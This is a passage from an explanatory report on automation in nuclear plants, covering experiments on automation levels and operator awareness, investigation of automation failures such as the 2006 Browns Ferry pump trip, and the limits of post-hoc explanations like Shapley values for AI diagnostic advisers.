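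This is a warning for control room designers, but not a reason to hide the automation. The pilots worked alone on fast, artificial tasks, and the extra information drew their attention away from those tasks. A reactor crew has several people, written procedures and usually more time. The experiment also mainly measured pilots' understanding of the overall situation, and an operator could follow the plant well for ten minutes without knowing how the automation would behave if a sensor failed. The recommendation agrees with the NRC's advice to put the reasons for an automated action one level down, where operators can call them up. The finding on handovers, like most of the studies of adaptive automation, supports leaving the choice to operators.

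### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Designers want transparent automation partly because they fear that automation makes the people who supervise it less alert. According to a presentation published by NASA, automation helps while it works, but when it fails, people who have lost track of the situation may respond badly. The more the automation does, the greater the benefit in normal operation and the greater the trouble when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Transparency is supposed to reduce the trouble when automation fails.

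*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 studies. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. The paper concedes that few of the studies put real operators in complex settings. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that only four of the 18 used participants who were not students.

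Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on a full-scope simulator, using data that appear to come from a 2002 Halden experiment. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure at four degrees of automation, from manual upwards. In the first half hour they tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, each operating a relief valve. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, so the automation could not continue to the next step. The crew could solve the problem by closing a block valve. A plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown activated the relief system again, and each time the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

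The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time or on the experts' scores for task performance. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the reverse of the lumberjack prediction. However, the operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased.

The size of the improvement in awareness depends on the test. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides give F(3, 63) = 2.68 for the difference among the four conditions, next to an effect size of 0.30. For a test of this kind, the effect size (partial eta squared) follows from F:

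(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

The two researchers later described the 30 per cent as a linear trend across the four degrees. That is a separate test, so both figures may be correct, but the overall difference among the conditions is much smaller than 0.30 suggests. The 63 in the formula also implies answers from 22 individual operators. Those answers are not fully independent, because operators in the same crew had just experienced the same events.

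Wickens and colleagues object mainly that the automation in this experiment never failed. The fault was in a relief valve, and the procedure system did not recommend a wrong step or mark an unfinished one as complete. A system that helps with faults might well improve fault handling as long as it works. They also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off between performance in good and bad conditions. They think the operators' own reports of difficulty deserved more weight.

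To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant readings had been, then compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used method of pausing a simulator to measure awareness, supported most of these objections, except the one about the valve, which she considered typical of many real automation failures. She added that eight crews were too few, that the failure could hardly have surprised a crew after the first scenario, and that operators who rate the readings at the end may already have worked out what happened. She also listed 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation and attributed 58 per cent of them to people being out of the loop.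 The list shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but not whether it is more common in highly automated aircraft than in others.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that crews had not mastered the stuck valve. Some never found the solution, and others found it in one scenario but were slow to apply it in the next. The researchers had also randomised the order of the conditions for each crew. They argued that no measure of situation awareness has been adequately validated for process control, including the ones their critics prefer. In an earlier response, they had added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They reported a power of 0.94 for this larger analysis, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed.

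The larger analysis resolves much of the complaint about sample size, although it could still have missed a smaller effect. It cannot resolve the complaint about what failed. The experiment gives some reassurance that crews using automated procedures can still deal with broken equipment, but very little that they could cope with an AI adviser that confidently names the wrong fault, because no crew received wrong advice.

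Another Halden experiment from the same year adds little. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, the published statistics imply that only six people took part. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

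It is also doubtful whether "degree of automation" has a definite meaning in a working plant. For a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six simulator scenarios by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification by counting how many automatic devices had acted, for how long, and how often people had done the work instead. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any ranking of the scenarios. Designers are usually advised to choose a moderate level of automation, but a plant as a whole may have no single level to choose.

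### Procedures that wait for consent and procedures that do not

Comparing levels of automation within a single procedure avoids some of this difficulty. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) tested participants on a simulated emergency procedure at two levels. Under management by consent, the automation waited for approval before acting, while under management by exception it acted unless the operator objected. These correspond to levels five and six on the ten-step scale, the levels that most research on function allocation favours.

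The researchers expected the higher level to reduce workload, and by one measure it did, since participants responded faster to a secondary task. But participants rated their own workload higher at that level, and changes in their heart rhythm also indicated higher workload. Several of the effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.4 to 0.6), meaning the averages differed by about half a standard deviation.

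Schreck and colleagues suggest that people adopt different strategies at the two levels. Someone who only has to object presses fewer buttons and so has time for a second task, but must keep watching for mistakes because the automation will act on any they miss. A designer who measured only reaction time would have concluded that management by exception was easier, but would have concluded the opposite from ratings alone. Workload also tended to be lower with the automated procedure than in an earlier study of conventional operation, although comparisons between studies are less reliable than those within one.

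The study also collected trust ratings. For comprehensibility, the next question would be whether participants notice when the automation is about to take a wrong step, and how much later they notice when it does not pause for confirmation. Lower workload or higher trust would be unwelcome if it came from participants no longer checking the automation.

### The Halden small-reactor experiments

Halden researchers have started to test systemic automation failures, which most experiments leave out. In these failures, the automation may work as designed while a faulty sensor gives it bad data, conditions exceed its limits or another automatic system works against it. The MCAS failures on the Boeing 737 MAX are an example.

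The experiments use a simulator of a small pressurised-water reactor. Halden acquired this basic-principles simulator, which is simpler than a full-scope one, in 2019 and assessed its suitability for experiments in 2020 (Blackett, 2023, *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research*). Each operator works alone in a small satellite laboratory called HAMMSAT, which has a single-unit version of the simulator with its original displays and built-in automation (Skraaning, 2024, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*).

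In Skraaning's example scenario, the automation works toward its own goals without information about a failure elsewhere in the plant. It compensates for the failure, which hides it from the operator, and automatic systems start to work against each other. The tank whose controller makes up for a leak is a mild version of this. The researchers want to learn how such failures affect operators and safety before testing measures that might help. This order makes sense because a display that helps with a simple breakdown may be useless when every automatic system is technically working.

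The programme for IFE's May 2025 meeting lists a talk by the team on a second HAMMSAT experiment. No results from either experiment appear to be public, so it is not yet known whether systemic failures are harder for reactor operators than ordinary ones, or which remedies work.

When the results appear, they will have limited relevance to today's control rooms because each operator works alone in the test, without a colleague who may question a reading or notice that a valve has opened too far. The test is closer to conditions in some new designs, in which one person may supervise a highly automated reactor for long periods. The simulator's original displays are another limitation, because if operators fail to recognise a problem, the researchers will have to work out whether the problem was too obscure or the displays did not show enough of it.

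## Recording and investigating automation failures

After a failure in a working plant, the license holder has only what the equipment recorded and what people remember, and it usually has to explain the event by a deadline. Researchers who want to know why a crew missed a problem in a simulator can run the simulation again.

### The duty to find a cause

Part 50 of the US federal nuclear regulations gives license holders two duties after a failure. One is correction, covered by Criterion XVI of Appendix B. When a license holder finds a significant problem with quality, it must determine the cause, act to prevent a repetition and report both to its own management. The NRC's *Corrective action* rule for spent fuel storage has almost the same wording and includes failures, malfunctions and defective equipment in its list of problems. The Idaho definition of traceability has much the same requirements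 but also includes the regulator.

Section 50.73 requires license holders to report certain events to the NRC, including most unplanned uses of the reactor protection system, even if an operator triggered the shutdown by hand. The report gives the cause of each failure, if known, and the planned corrections. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the rule to give license holders 60 days to submit the report, effective January 2001.

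These duties do not cover every automation failure. Appendix B applies to work that affects safety functions, and much of a plant's automation, often including the water-level controller, officially has no safety function. License holders normally investigate failures of such equipment anyway, and they must report a controller failure that ends in a shutdown. But if an AI adviser gave a wrong diagnosis and the crew noticed and ignored it, the license holder would probably not have to investigate or report the mistake, even though it would be a useful warning.

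The NRC may soon offer an alternative to Appendix B. Its proposed 2026 rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes a new appendix of "streamlined" quality assurance criteria, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. License holders could choose to adopt these criteria, which NRC staff were still presenting at public meetings in August (NRC, 2026). The new appendix would determine how strictly a plant that adopted it must find and remove the causes of failures.

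British law leaves more to the licence holder. The British regulator, ONR, attaches the same 36 conditions to nuclear site licences, and condition 7 requires adequate arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents. Unlike Criterion XVI, the condition does not itself require the licence holder to determine the cause or take corrective action that prevents repetition. ONR has to judge whether the arrangements are adequate.

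### Browns Ferry, August 2006

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The unit is a boiling-water reactor, in which water boils inside the reactor and the pumps push it through the core. The NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), a notice to other license holders, explains that the sudden loss of flow left the reactor's power too high for the remaining flow, which can make the core unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as plant procedures required. It was at 40 per cent power at the time, according to a letter the NRC (2007) sent to Congress.

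Each pump had a variable frequency drive, which sets the motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. The controllers of both drives had stopped responding. Operators switched the control power off and on, reset the controllers and restarted the drives. The license holder, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), also found that the controller for the condensate demineralizer, which purifies the water returning from the turbine, had failed at the same time, despite having a redundant processor. All three controllers were on the same plant network.

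TVA concluded that the drive controllers had failed because of excessive traffic on this network. In a basic network, devices send many messages to every other device, and each recipient must read a message before discarding it. A 10-megabit network like the one at Browns Ferry can carry about 14,900 of the smallest standard messages a second. If a controller repeated its calculations every 50 milliseconds and needed 0.1 milliseconds to discard a message, in the worst case about 740 messages would arrive during each cycle. Discarding them would take 74 milliseconds, so the controller would fall further behind with each cycle.

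TVA tested the drive controllers on site to check its explanation. Heavy network traffic made them fail, and the existing network could carry enough traffic to cause such a failure. NRC staff found that these results agreed with industry literature and other test reports.

TVA could not establish which failure came first. The demineralizer controller might have failed and flooded the network, which then disabled the drives. Or another device might have flooded the network and disabled all three controllers. The supplier of the demineralizer controller thought the traffic had probably caused the controller's failure, but the supplier had an interest in that answer. The NRC also took seriously the possibility that the controller had failed first, because it knew of cases elsewhere in which one device with a memory fault had flooded a network. The Register (2007) reported that the demineralizer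 controller appeared to be responsible, which is more definite than the notice it cited.

TVA disconnected the Unit 3 drives from the network before restarting the reactor, and did the same on Unit 2. It also developed a firewall that limits connections and traffic to a vulnerable device, and installed one on the drive controllers and the demineralizer controller of each unit.

This was a good correction because it did not depend on knowing which device had failed first. If TVA had only replaced the demineralizer controller, another device could have stopped the pumps again. TVA had found out why the pumps stopped and how to prevent it, but not how the event began. The source of the traffic may therefore have stayed in the plant, where it could still disable any device without a firewall.

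TVA's report to the NRC is dated 17 October, 59 days after the event. The NRC sent its notice to other plants the following April. The NRC expected them to consider whether they had the same weakness, but did not require them to act.

### What the record has to contain

A good record lets an investigator work out what information the automation received, what it did with it, and what the crew could see. For the water-level controller, a graph of the level is not enough to show all of this.

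| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs as the controller received them | The controller may have received a different value from the one the plant computer stored |
| Internal state and mode | The same inputs can produce different outputs |
| Outputs | The valve may not have followed the command |
| Operator actions | An operator may have changed the target or switched to manual |
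| What the screens displayed | The crew may have had the wrong page open, or seen an old value |
| Software version and settings | Somebody may have changed both since the event |
| Synchronised time | The order of events often decides between two explanations |

An accident investigation in aviation shows why the inputs have to be recorded as received. In 2008 an Airbus flying as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains that part of the aircraft's electronics had sent some data with the wrong label, so other computers misread them as the angle of attack. The errors were so brief that they could get past the checks on the data. Recording only smoothed or averaged values might have removed the evidence.

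The logging interval also matters when events are brief. Suppose the water-level controller runs its logic every 50 milliseconds, while the plant computer stores readings once a second. The controller then completes 20 cycles between stored readings. In that time, a sensor reading can jump, the controller can change mode and the valve can start to close. The log shows none of these changes at 14:02:07 and all of them at 14:02:08, so it is consistent with all six possible orders of the three events. If two events are one cycle apart, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a stored reading falls between them.

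The remedy is to record every cycle, or each change with its own time stamp. Recording 500 eight-byte signals 20 times a second takes about 7 gigabytes a day, which is not much for a modern disk. Even this record cannot show which of two sensor changes within one cycle came first, but the controller reads them together, so their order does not affect its actions.

Events on different devices are harder to put in order because each device may have its own clock. A clock whose rate is off by 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for cheap electronics, drifts by 1.7 seconds a day. Regular synchronisation reduces the error but does not remove it. If each clock can be wrong by 30 milliseconds, an investigator can be sure of the order of two events only when their time stamps differ by more than 60 milliseconds.

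At Browns Ferry, a time-stamped record of the network traffic, including the sender of each message, could probably have shown which device started the flood, but it might not have shown why.

### From requirement to code to test

A record of the event shows what the automation did, but an investigator also needs to know what it was supposed to do. Software developers can link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. Software engineers also call this traceability, in a narrower sense than the Idaho one.

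Suppose the water-level controller is required to hold the valve still and alert the crew if a level sensor fails. The programmer writes code that treats any reading below 0 or above 100 per cent as a failure. The tester feeds in a reading of 120 per cent, the controller holds the valve, and the test passes. Two years later, a sensor freezes at 51 per cent. The controller accepts the reading, which is slightly above its target, and keeps closing the valve until the reactor shuts down.

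The investigator can follow the links back from the valve command to the code, and from there to the requirement and the test. The code did what the programmer intended, and the test was correct for what it covered. The mistake was that nobody had defined what "fails" means. If the license holder only replaced the sensor, the next sensor to freeze would cause the same shutdown. The license holder needs a new requirement to detect frozen readings, perhaps by comparing several sensors, along with new code and a new test.

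If the requirement had covered frozen readings but the code had not, the programmer would have made the mistake, and the investigator would also have to ask why no test had caught it. After the correction, the links also show which other requirements depend on the changed code, and so which tests to repeat.

Complete traceability links cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. If no one specifies how much network traffic a pump drive has to withstand, the drive can pass every test and still have the weakness that stopped the pumps at Browns Ferry. License holders also often lack the links for equipment they buy. All the controllers that failed at Browns Ferry ran proprietary software. TVA could test the drives from the outside to find the traffic level that made them fail, but it would have needed the supplier's help to correct the software.

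### Working through an investigation

Preserving the evidence comes first, but it can conflict with running the plant. Many recorders overwrite their oldest data, so a 50-gigabyte disk that fills at 7 gigabytes a day holds only about a week. Restarting a controller can erase its working memory. The operators at Browns Ferry had good reason to restart the drives, but doing so may have lost evidence about which device failed first. Designers can avoid this conflict by making a controller save its state to permanent memory before it resets.

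Investigators should talk to the crew early, before the operators have seen the graphs and adjusted their memories to match. Even honest witnesses can blame themselves for what the automation did. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment in which teams flew a simulated drone with a teammate they believed was autonomous but was actually a person making deliberate mistakes. Some participants decided that the mistakes must be their own, because the AI should know the task better than they did. They were new to the task, so licensed operators might be more confident, but investigators should still check an operator's admission of error against the record.

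The investigator then combines the logs into one timeline, corrects for differences between the clocks and marks where the order of events is uncertain. If the investigator fills these gaps with the most plausible account, people can later mistake it for evidence.

An engineer can replay the event by feeding the recorded inputs to an identical controller with the same software version and settings, but the replay must also start from the original controller's internal state. Suppose the controller opens the valve by 2 percentage points for each point that the level is too low, plus 0.1 percentage points per second for each point of shortfall. If the level has been 2 points low for 100 seconds and is now 3 points low, the controller opens the valve by 26 points, 6 for the present shortfall and 20 for the accumulated shortfall. A replay that starts without the accumulated shortfall opens it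 by only 6, and the engineer might conclude that the real controller had malfunctioned.

Even a successful replay shows only that the controller would respond in this way to those inputs. To find out where the inputs came from and why the plant responded as it did, investigators have to compare rival causes. Suppose the reactor has shut down because of low water in the steam generator. Four possible causes would leave different traces:

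| Possible cause | Level sensors | Command to valve | Valve position | Feedwater flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's sensor reads too high | Disagree | Close | Closes | Falls |
| Controller has frozen | Agree that level is falling | Unchanged | Unchanged | Steady but too low |
| Valve is stuck | Agree that level is falling | Open | Unchanged | Steady but too low |
| Another program has closed an isolation valve | Agree that level is falling | Open | Opens | Falls to almost nothing |

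The most useful measurements are those that would differ depending on the cause, so an investigator should look for these instead of collecting more data that fits the favoured explanation. A test can sometimes distinguish between causes when the existing record is not enough. TVA's test showed that traffic could stop the drives, but it could not distinguish between the two remaining explanations because both involved the same traffic.

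The next step is to look for the same fault elsewhere. Another controller can share the software, the settings, the supplier or the calibration procedure, even if it does a different job. TVA extended its correction to Unit 2, where the pumps had not stopped. For the frozen level sensor, the license holder would have to check every controller whose code detects a failed sensor only when its reading is impossible.

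After correcting the fault, the license holder has to confirm that the correction works. It can do this by reproducing the failure on the old version, applying the same conditions to the corrected one, and then repeating the linked tests in case the change has broken something else. Waiting to see whether the failure returns is a poor method because it takes much longer. If a fault occurs at random and causes a shutdown once a year on average, there is a 92 per cent chance of a month without one even if the correction has done nothing. It would take three years without such a shutdown to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen below one a year.

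### Failures without a broken part

Investigators who look for a broken part often find one, but in some failures every part passes its test. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024; first published online in 2023) classifies the ways automation fails. It has three categories for failures that come from automation and a separate one for human and organisational problems. The examples from feedwater control are illustrations.

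| Category | What goes wrong | Example from feedwater control |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Bad hardware, programming or logic, or a loss of power, makes the automation fail | The controller's processor stops |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation gets bad data, exceeds its limits, hides a fault or works against other automation | A program closes an isolation valve, and the level controller opens its own valve in vain |
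| Breakdown of human-automation interaction | The design misleads operators, hides what they need or blocks their actions | The controller changes mode without telling the crew |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | Poor training, fatigue, wrong settings or unsuitable policies get in the way | An operator enters the wrong target level |

Searching for a broken part works well for most elementary failures. For a systemic failure, it can lead the investigator to conclude that the automation was not at fault and stop too early. The list in Skraaning's slides includes automation that hides a component failure, like the level controller that compensates for a leak. In their reply to critics, Skraaning and Jamieson classify Air Transat flight 236, which ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 and glided to a safe landing, as a case in which an active automatic system hid a component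 failure.

The same reply describes work by Emilie Roth on the accidents at Fukushima Daiichi. She found "race" and "corner" conditions in the automation, which led to different outcomes in similar reactors after the same disaster. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two events comes first, while a corner condition arises from an unusual combination of circumstances. An investigator who cannot tell the order of events from the log can easily miss a race condition, because each component may have responded correctly to what it received.

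A list of possible failures made at the design stage may not help. Many engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. Skraaning and Jamieson point out that this method typically considers one failure at a time and covers only failures that somebody has thought of. It is therefore weakest at identifying the combinations that cause systemic failures.

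The category of interaction breakdowns matters most when an operator appears to have made the mistake. If the crew closed the feedwater valve during swell, the record will correctly show that an operator's action caused the shutdown, but the investigator still has to find out what the display showed and whether training covered swell. Otherwise, the license holder will probably retrain one operator without changing the display.

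The evidence that other people can use the categories is encouraging but indirect. In a review of 164 studies of automated driving, Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failure events into them. They classed 88 per cent as interaction breakdowns, and only two studies included systemic failures. Researchers had chosen these failures for experiments, so the figures don't show how often each kind happens on the road or in a nuclear plant.

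### Whether a mechanism is a cause

The main criticism of the classification, which Endsley raised, is that it mixes causes with effects. Chiou (2024) gives an example in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. The classification's human and organisational problems include operators not knowing the automation because of inadequate training. But a poor display might be why they never learned it on the job. The same lack of knowledge then belongs in two categories, and the license holder could correct either the training or the display.

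Van Paassen and colleagues similarly argue that the categories are based on the visible symptoms of design problems. They instead propose four classes based on how people and automation work together. Basic failures have causes such as broken sensors. In design-induced failures, the automation works as programmed in a situation its designers misjudged. In one incident, a cockpit door opened automatically, as designed, when an airliner lost cabin pressure, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The other two classes are poor coordination with people or other machines, and interference among several automatic functions. Their scheme separates a designer's wrong assumption from a broken part more clearly, which helps a license holder decide who should make the correction, but it does not establish which cause came first either.

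Skraaning and Jamieson reply that their categories contain mechanisms, not root causes. They define a mechanism as a characteristic pattern of behaviour that someone can recognise as an event unfolds, such as erratic automation caused by a badly configured sensor. They distinguish it from the trigger that started the event and from the operators' response. They also say that a classification is meant to sort things, not to show how one leads to another, and that they designed theirs to help researchers create realistic failures in experiments.

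This is a fair defence of the classification, but it means that an investigator still has to find the causes after choosing a category. "Automation hid a leak" describes what happened but does not identify anything the license holder can correct. The leak may have come from corrosion, and it may have gone unnoticed because nobody specified an alert for unusually high inflow, both of which the license holder can address.

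Browns Ferry shows why it is useful to separate the mechanism of a failure from its trigger. TVA established that heavy network traffic had disabled the drives, and could prevent this without identifying the source of the traffic. The event is harder to classify without knowing the source. If the demineralizer controller flooded the network, the event was a systemic failure, because one automatic system disabled another. That description would not fit if the traffic came from a device with no part in the automation, although the drives had the same weakness in either case.

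Categories can also influence who is blamed. Chiou warns that after an accident, the term "automation failure" directs attention to the technology, while "human performance challenges" directs it to the operators. Neither term makes it easy to hold organisations or regulators responsible for problems they already knew about. She suggests letting one event have several overlapping labels, so that everyone responsible for part of the problem has to work on it together. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded some of their categories in response to this concern.

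Sources disagree about whether a complex failure has one correct cause. Skraaning and Jamieson avoid explanations that describe an accident as a single chain of failures, and Cooke argues that unexpected interactions make it hard to identify any single point of failure. Criterion XVI, however, requires the license holder to determine "the cause". In practice, a license holder can meet the criterion by identifying several conditions and showing that each one it corrects was necessary for the event. For the frozen level sensor, these conditions would include the sensor, the vague requirement and a test that did not include a plausible but false reading. The license holder should correct the vague requirement even if it never finds out why the sensor froze.

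## Explaining the output of AI systems to operators

The investigator of the frozen level sensor could trace the controller's mistake to one line of code, and an instructor could have taught operators the rule it contained. An AI adviser that has learned from examples has no such line. Training adjusted the adviser's internal numbers until its answers matched the examples, and engineers can inspect all of those numbers without learning why it diagnosed a leak rather than a stuck valve.

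### Why a trained model is hard to understand

*Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly small neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of simple sums. It takes in 391 readings from a simulated plant and classifies the plant's state as normal operation or one of 15 abnormal events. The published layer sizes imply roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers, which start at roughly random values. During training, the computer feeds in an example with a known answer, shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody programs in the rule that high radiation in a steam line points to a leaking tube. If the network has learned this, the knowledge is spread over thousands of numbers that also affect its other answers.

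Two nearly identical plant states can therefore get different diagnoses. An ordinary alarm also switches abruptly, but at a documented limit that an engineer chose. In a trained model, the boundary between two diagnoses is a by-product of the training examples. The adviser might give a leak a probability of 0.51 and a stuck relief valve 0.49, and a change in pressure too small to see on a graph could reverse their order. With 391 inputs, nobody can map all of these boundaries in advance.

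*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes three further practical problems with diagnostic models. They may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training examples, give wrong diagnoses when instruments are faulty, and perform worse in a real plant than on the simulator that produced the examples.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

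Designers can avoid some of this by building a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few weights. They can also build an opaque model and explain its output with a separate method, which is called post-hoc explanation. Skraaning and colleagues list the usual methods: approximating the model with a simpler one, estimating how much each input influenced the output, and drawing a picture of the model.

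A readable model is useful in a plant because it serves as its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. If a decision tree diagnoses a tube leak whenever steam-line radiation is high and reactor pressure is falling, the crew can learn the rule in training and predict its diagnoses. They can also see that a faulty radiation monitor can cause a wrong diagnosis. After a wrong diagnosis, an investigator can find the branch responsible and the license holder can change it.

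Designers might choose an opaque model because plant faults overlap and a short decision tree may not be able to separate them. A tree big enough to handle 391 readings and hundreds of possible events could have thousands of branches, too many for people to read in practice. An opaque model might also detect a fault earlier, from a combination of small changes that no one had thought to write down. These are empirical claims, so a designer who wants an opaque model should have to show that it beats the best readable one by a margin that matters to the crew. A slight gain in accuracy on a simulator probably wouldn't justify the opaque model, but an extra minute of warning might.

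Skraaning and colleagues point out that AI developers originally created post-hoc explanations to find out what their own models were doing. These explanations are now increasingly meant for users, but their design has been slower to change. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) cites a review of industrial fault diagnosis that found significant gaps in explanation for end users, and notes that the usual output is a set of scores or a plot designed for data scientists.

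Diagnosis can also start from physics. Suppose water flows from a pump through meter A, along a pipe, through meter B and into a tank. Meter A reads 50 kg/s and meter B reads 45 kg/s. Because mass is conserved, either the pipe leaks or one of the meters is wrong. The pump's speed and pressure imply a flow of 50 kg/s, which supports meter A, and the tank is filling at 45 kg/s, which supports meter B. The remaining explanation is a leak of 5 kg/s between the meters. An operator can repeat every step of this reasoning from the displays.

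Argonne's PRO-AID uses a physics-based approach to diagnose faults. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) write that they added a language model to a diagnostic tool because operators need more than a bare diagnosis to make informed decisions. The physics-based approach has drawbacks. Engineers must write and maintain equations for the equipment, and several faults can produce the same pattern if a plant has too few instruments. A worn bearing may not upset any balance of mass or energy until it fails, so a model trained on vibration data could be better at detecting that fault. For leaks, blockages and faulty flow meters, however, a designer would need a good reason to prefer an opaque model.

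### A worked explanation

Many post-hoc explanations use Shapley values. *CS-SHAP* (2025) traces the method to game theory, where it divides a profit or a cost fairly among the partners who produced it together. Applied to a model, the method divides the change in the output among the inputs.

Take an invented adviser that looks for a leak using two signs, low pressure and high radiation. It gives these probabilities:

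| Signs present | Leak probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Low pressure only | 0.40 |
| High radiation only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Both signs are present, so the adviser's output is 0.90, and the explanation has to account for the rise of 0.80 above the starting value. The credit for each sign depends on which one is added first, so the method averages each sign's credit over both orders.

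| Order | Credit to low pressure | Credit to high radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Radiation first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The credits add up to 0.80, as they always must. *An Explainable Deep Learning-Based Predictive Maintenance Solution for Air Compressor Condition Monitoring* gives the general formula for n inputs, where S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i:

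credit for i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

With two inputs, each weight is one half. The number of groups doubles with every added input, so an exact calculation for 391 readings would involve more than 10¹¹⁷ groups. Software therefore estimates the credits from a sample.

The credits depend on what the present case is compared with, and the crew may never hear about that choice. The starting value is usually the model's average output over a set of reference data. If half of those data came from leaks and the average was 0.50, the credits would add up to only 0.40, even though neither the plant nor the model had changed.

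An operator might easily read too much into "pressure 0.35, radiation 0.45". These numbers describe how the model reached 0.90, and they would be the same if a failed monitor had produced the radiation reading and there were no leak. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) used Shapley values on a fault classifier for energy systems. In one of its two worked cases, the contributions seemed to point to a fault, but the model's prediction was wrong.

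The credits assigned to the inputs also don't show whether the training data covered the plant's current state. The method produces an equally neat breakdown of the output even for a kind of accident that was absent from the training data. Developers of nuclear accident models often don't provide this information either. According to *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), they mostly report overall accuracy and rarely show for which scenarios the predictions hold.

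The credits are also unreliable for predicting how the model's output will change. If the pressure recovers while the radiation stays high, an operator might subtract 0.35 from 0.90 and expect 0.55, but the adviser will give 0.50. Low pressure adds more when radiation is already high, and averaging the two orders hides this. The error is small here, but it can be much larger in a model with hundreds of inputs that affect one another. Operators could predict the adviser's output better from the table of four probabilities, but no one could draw up such a table for a real model.

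### Demonstrations on simulators and recorded data

Shin and colleagues made one of the most detailed recent attempts to turn such scores into something operators can use. They trained their network on 425 scenarios from a full-scope simulator of a pressurised-water reactor, each 60 seconds long, and tested it on 315 new ones. It reached an accuracy of 0.9998.

One wrong scenario out of 315 would lower the accuracy to 0.9968, so the reported accuracy must be based on smaller units, presumably single seconds. The test would then contain 18,900 seconds, with about four diagnosed wrongly, but seconds from the same scenario are far from independent. Even 315 flawless scenarios would support only a claim of less than about one wrong diagnosis in 100, at 95 per cent confidence, and only for the same 15 events on the same simulator. Two comparison networks scored 0.9998 and 0.9999, so the test was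 also too easy to show which design is better, or whether the task needed an opaque model at all.

Shin and colleagues explain a diagnosis by passing credit for it backwards through the network to the plant readings. If one connection contributed 3 to a sum and another contributed 1, the first gets three quarters of the credit. This produced some odd results. For a leaking steam generator tube, the three highest-ranked systems included the essential service water system, which an operator would not connect with such a leak. The researchers therefore added a filter that uses a simplified map of how water, steam and energy move through the plant to trace what the diagnosed event could affect. It keeps the path with the most credit and hides everything else. On the display, the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's water under pressure, then replaced the service water system.

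The filtered explanation is easier to follow but describes the network less accurately. If a service water reading did influence a leak diagnosis, the network may have learned a quirk of the simulator, and the filter removes the only visible sign of it. Because the filter starts from the event that the network has diagnosed, a crew given a wrong diagnosis will see only reasons that fit it. Shin and colleagues also drop evidence against the diagnosis to spare operators conflicting information, but a crew needs that evidence most when the diagnosis is wrong. A sensible compromise would be to keep the raw scores for engineers and let operators call up the contrary readings.

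A further result suggests that short explanations leave out much of what the network uses. Shin and colleagues replaced the ten highest-ranked readings with normal values, one after another, to see whether the network would start to fail. Its performance over the ten steps scored 9.38 out of a possible 10. Two other explanation methods scored 9.60 and 9.96, where a higher score means the method was worse at finding the readings that mattered. The network still performed well without its "most relevant" inputs, so it is apparently drawing on many others, and a crew shown only three components learns little about those.

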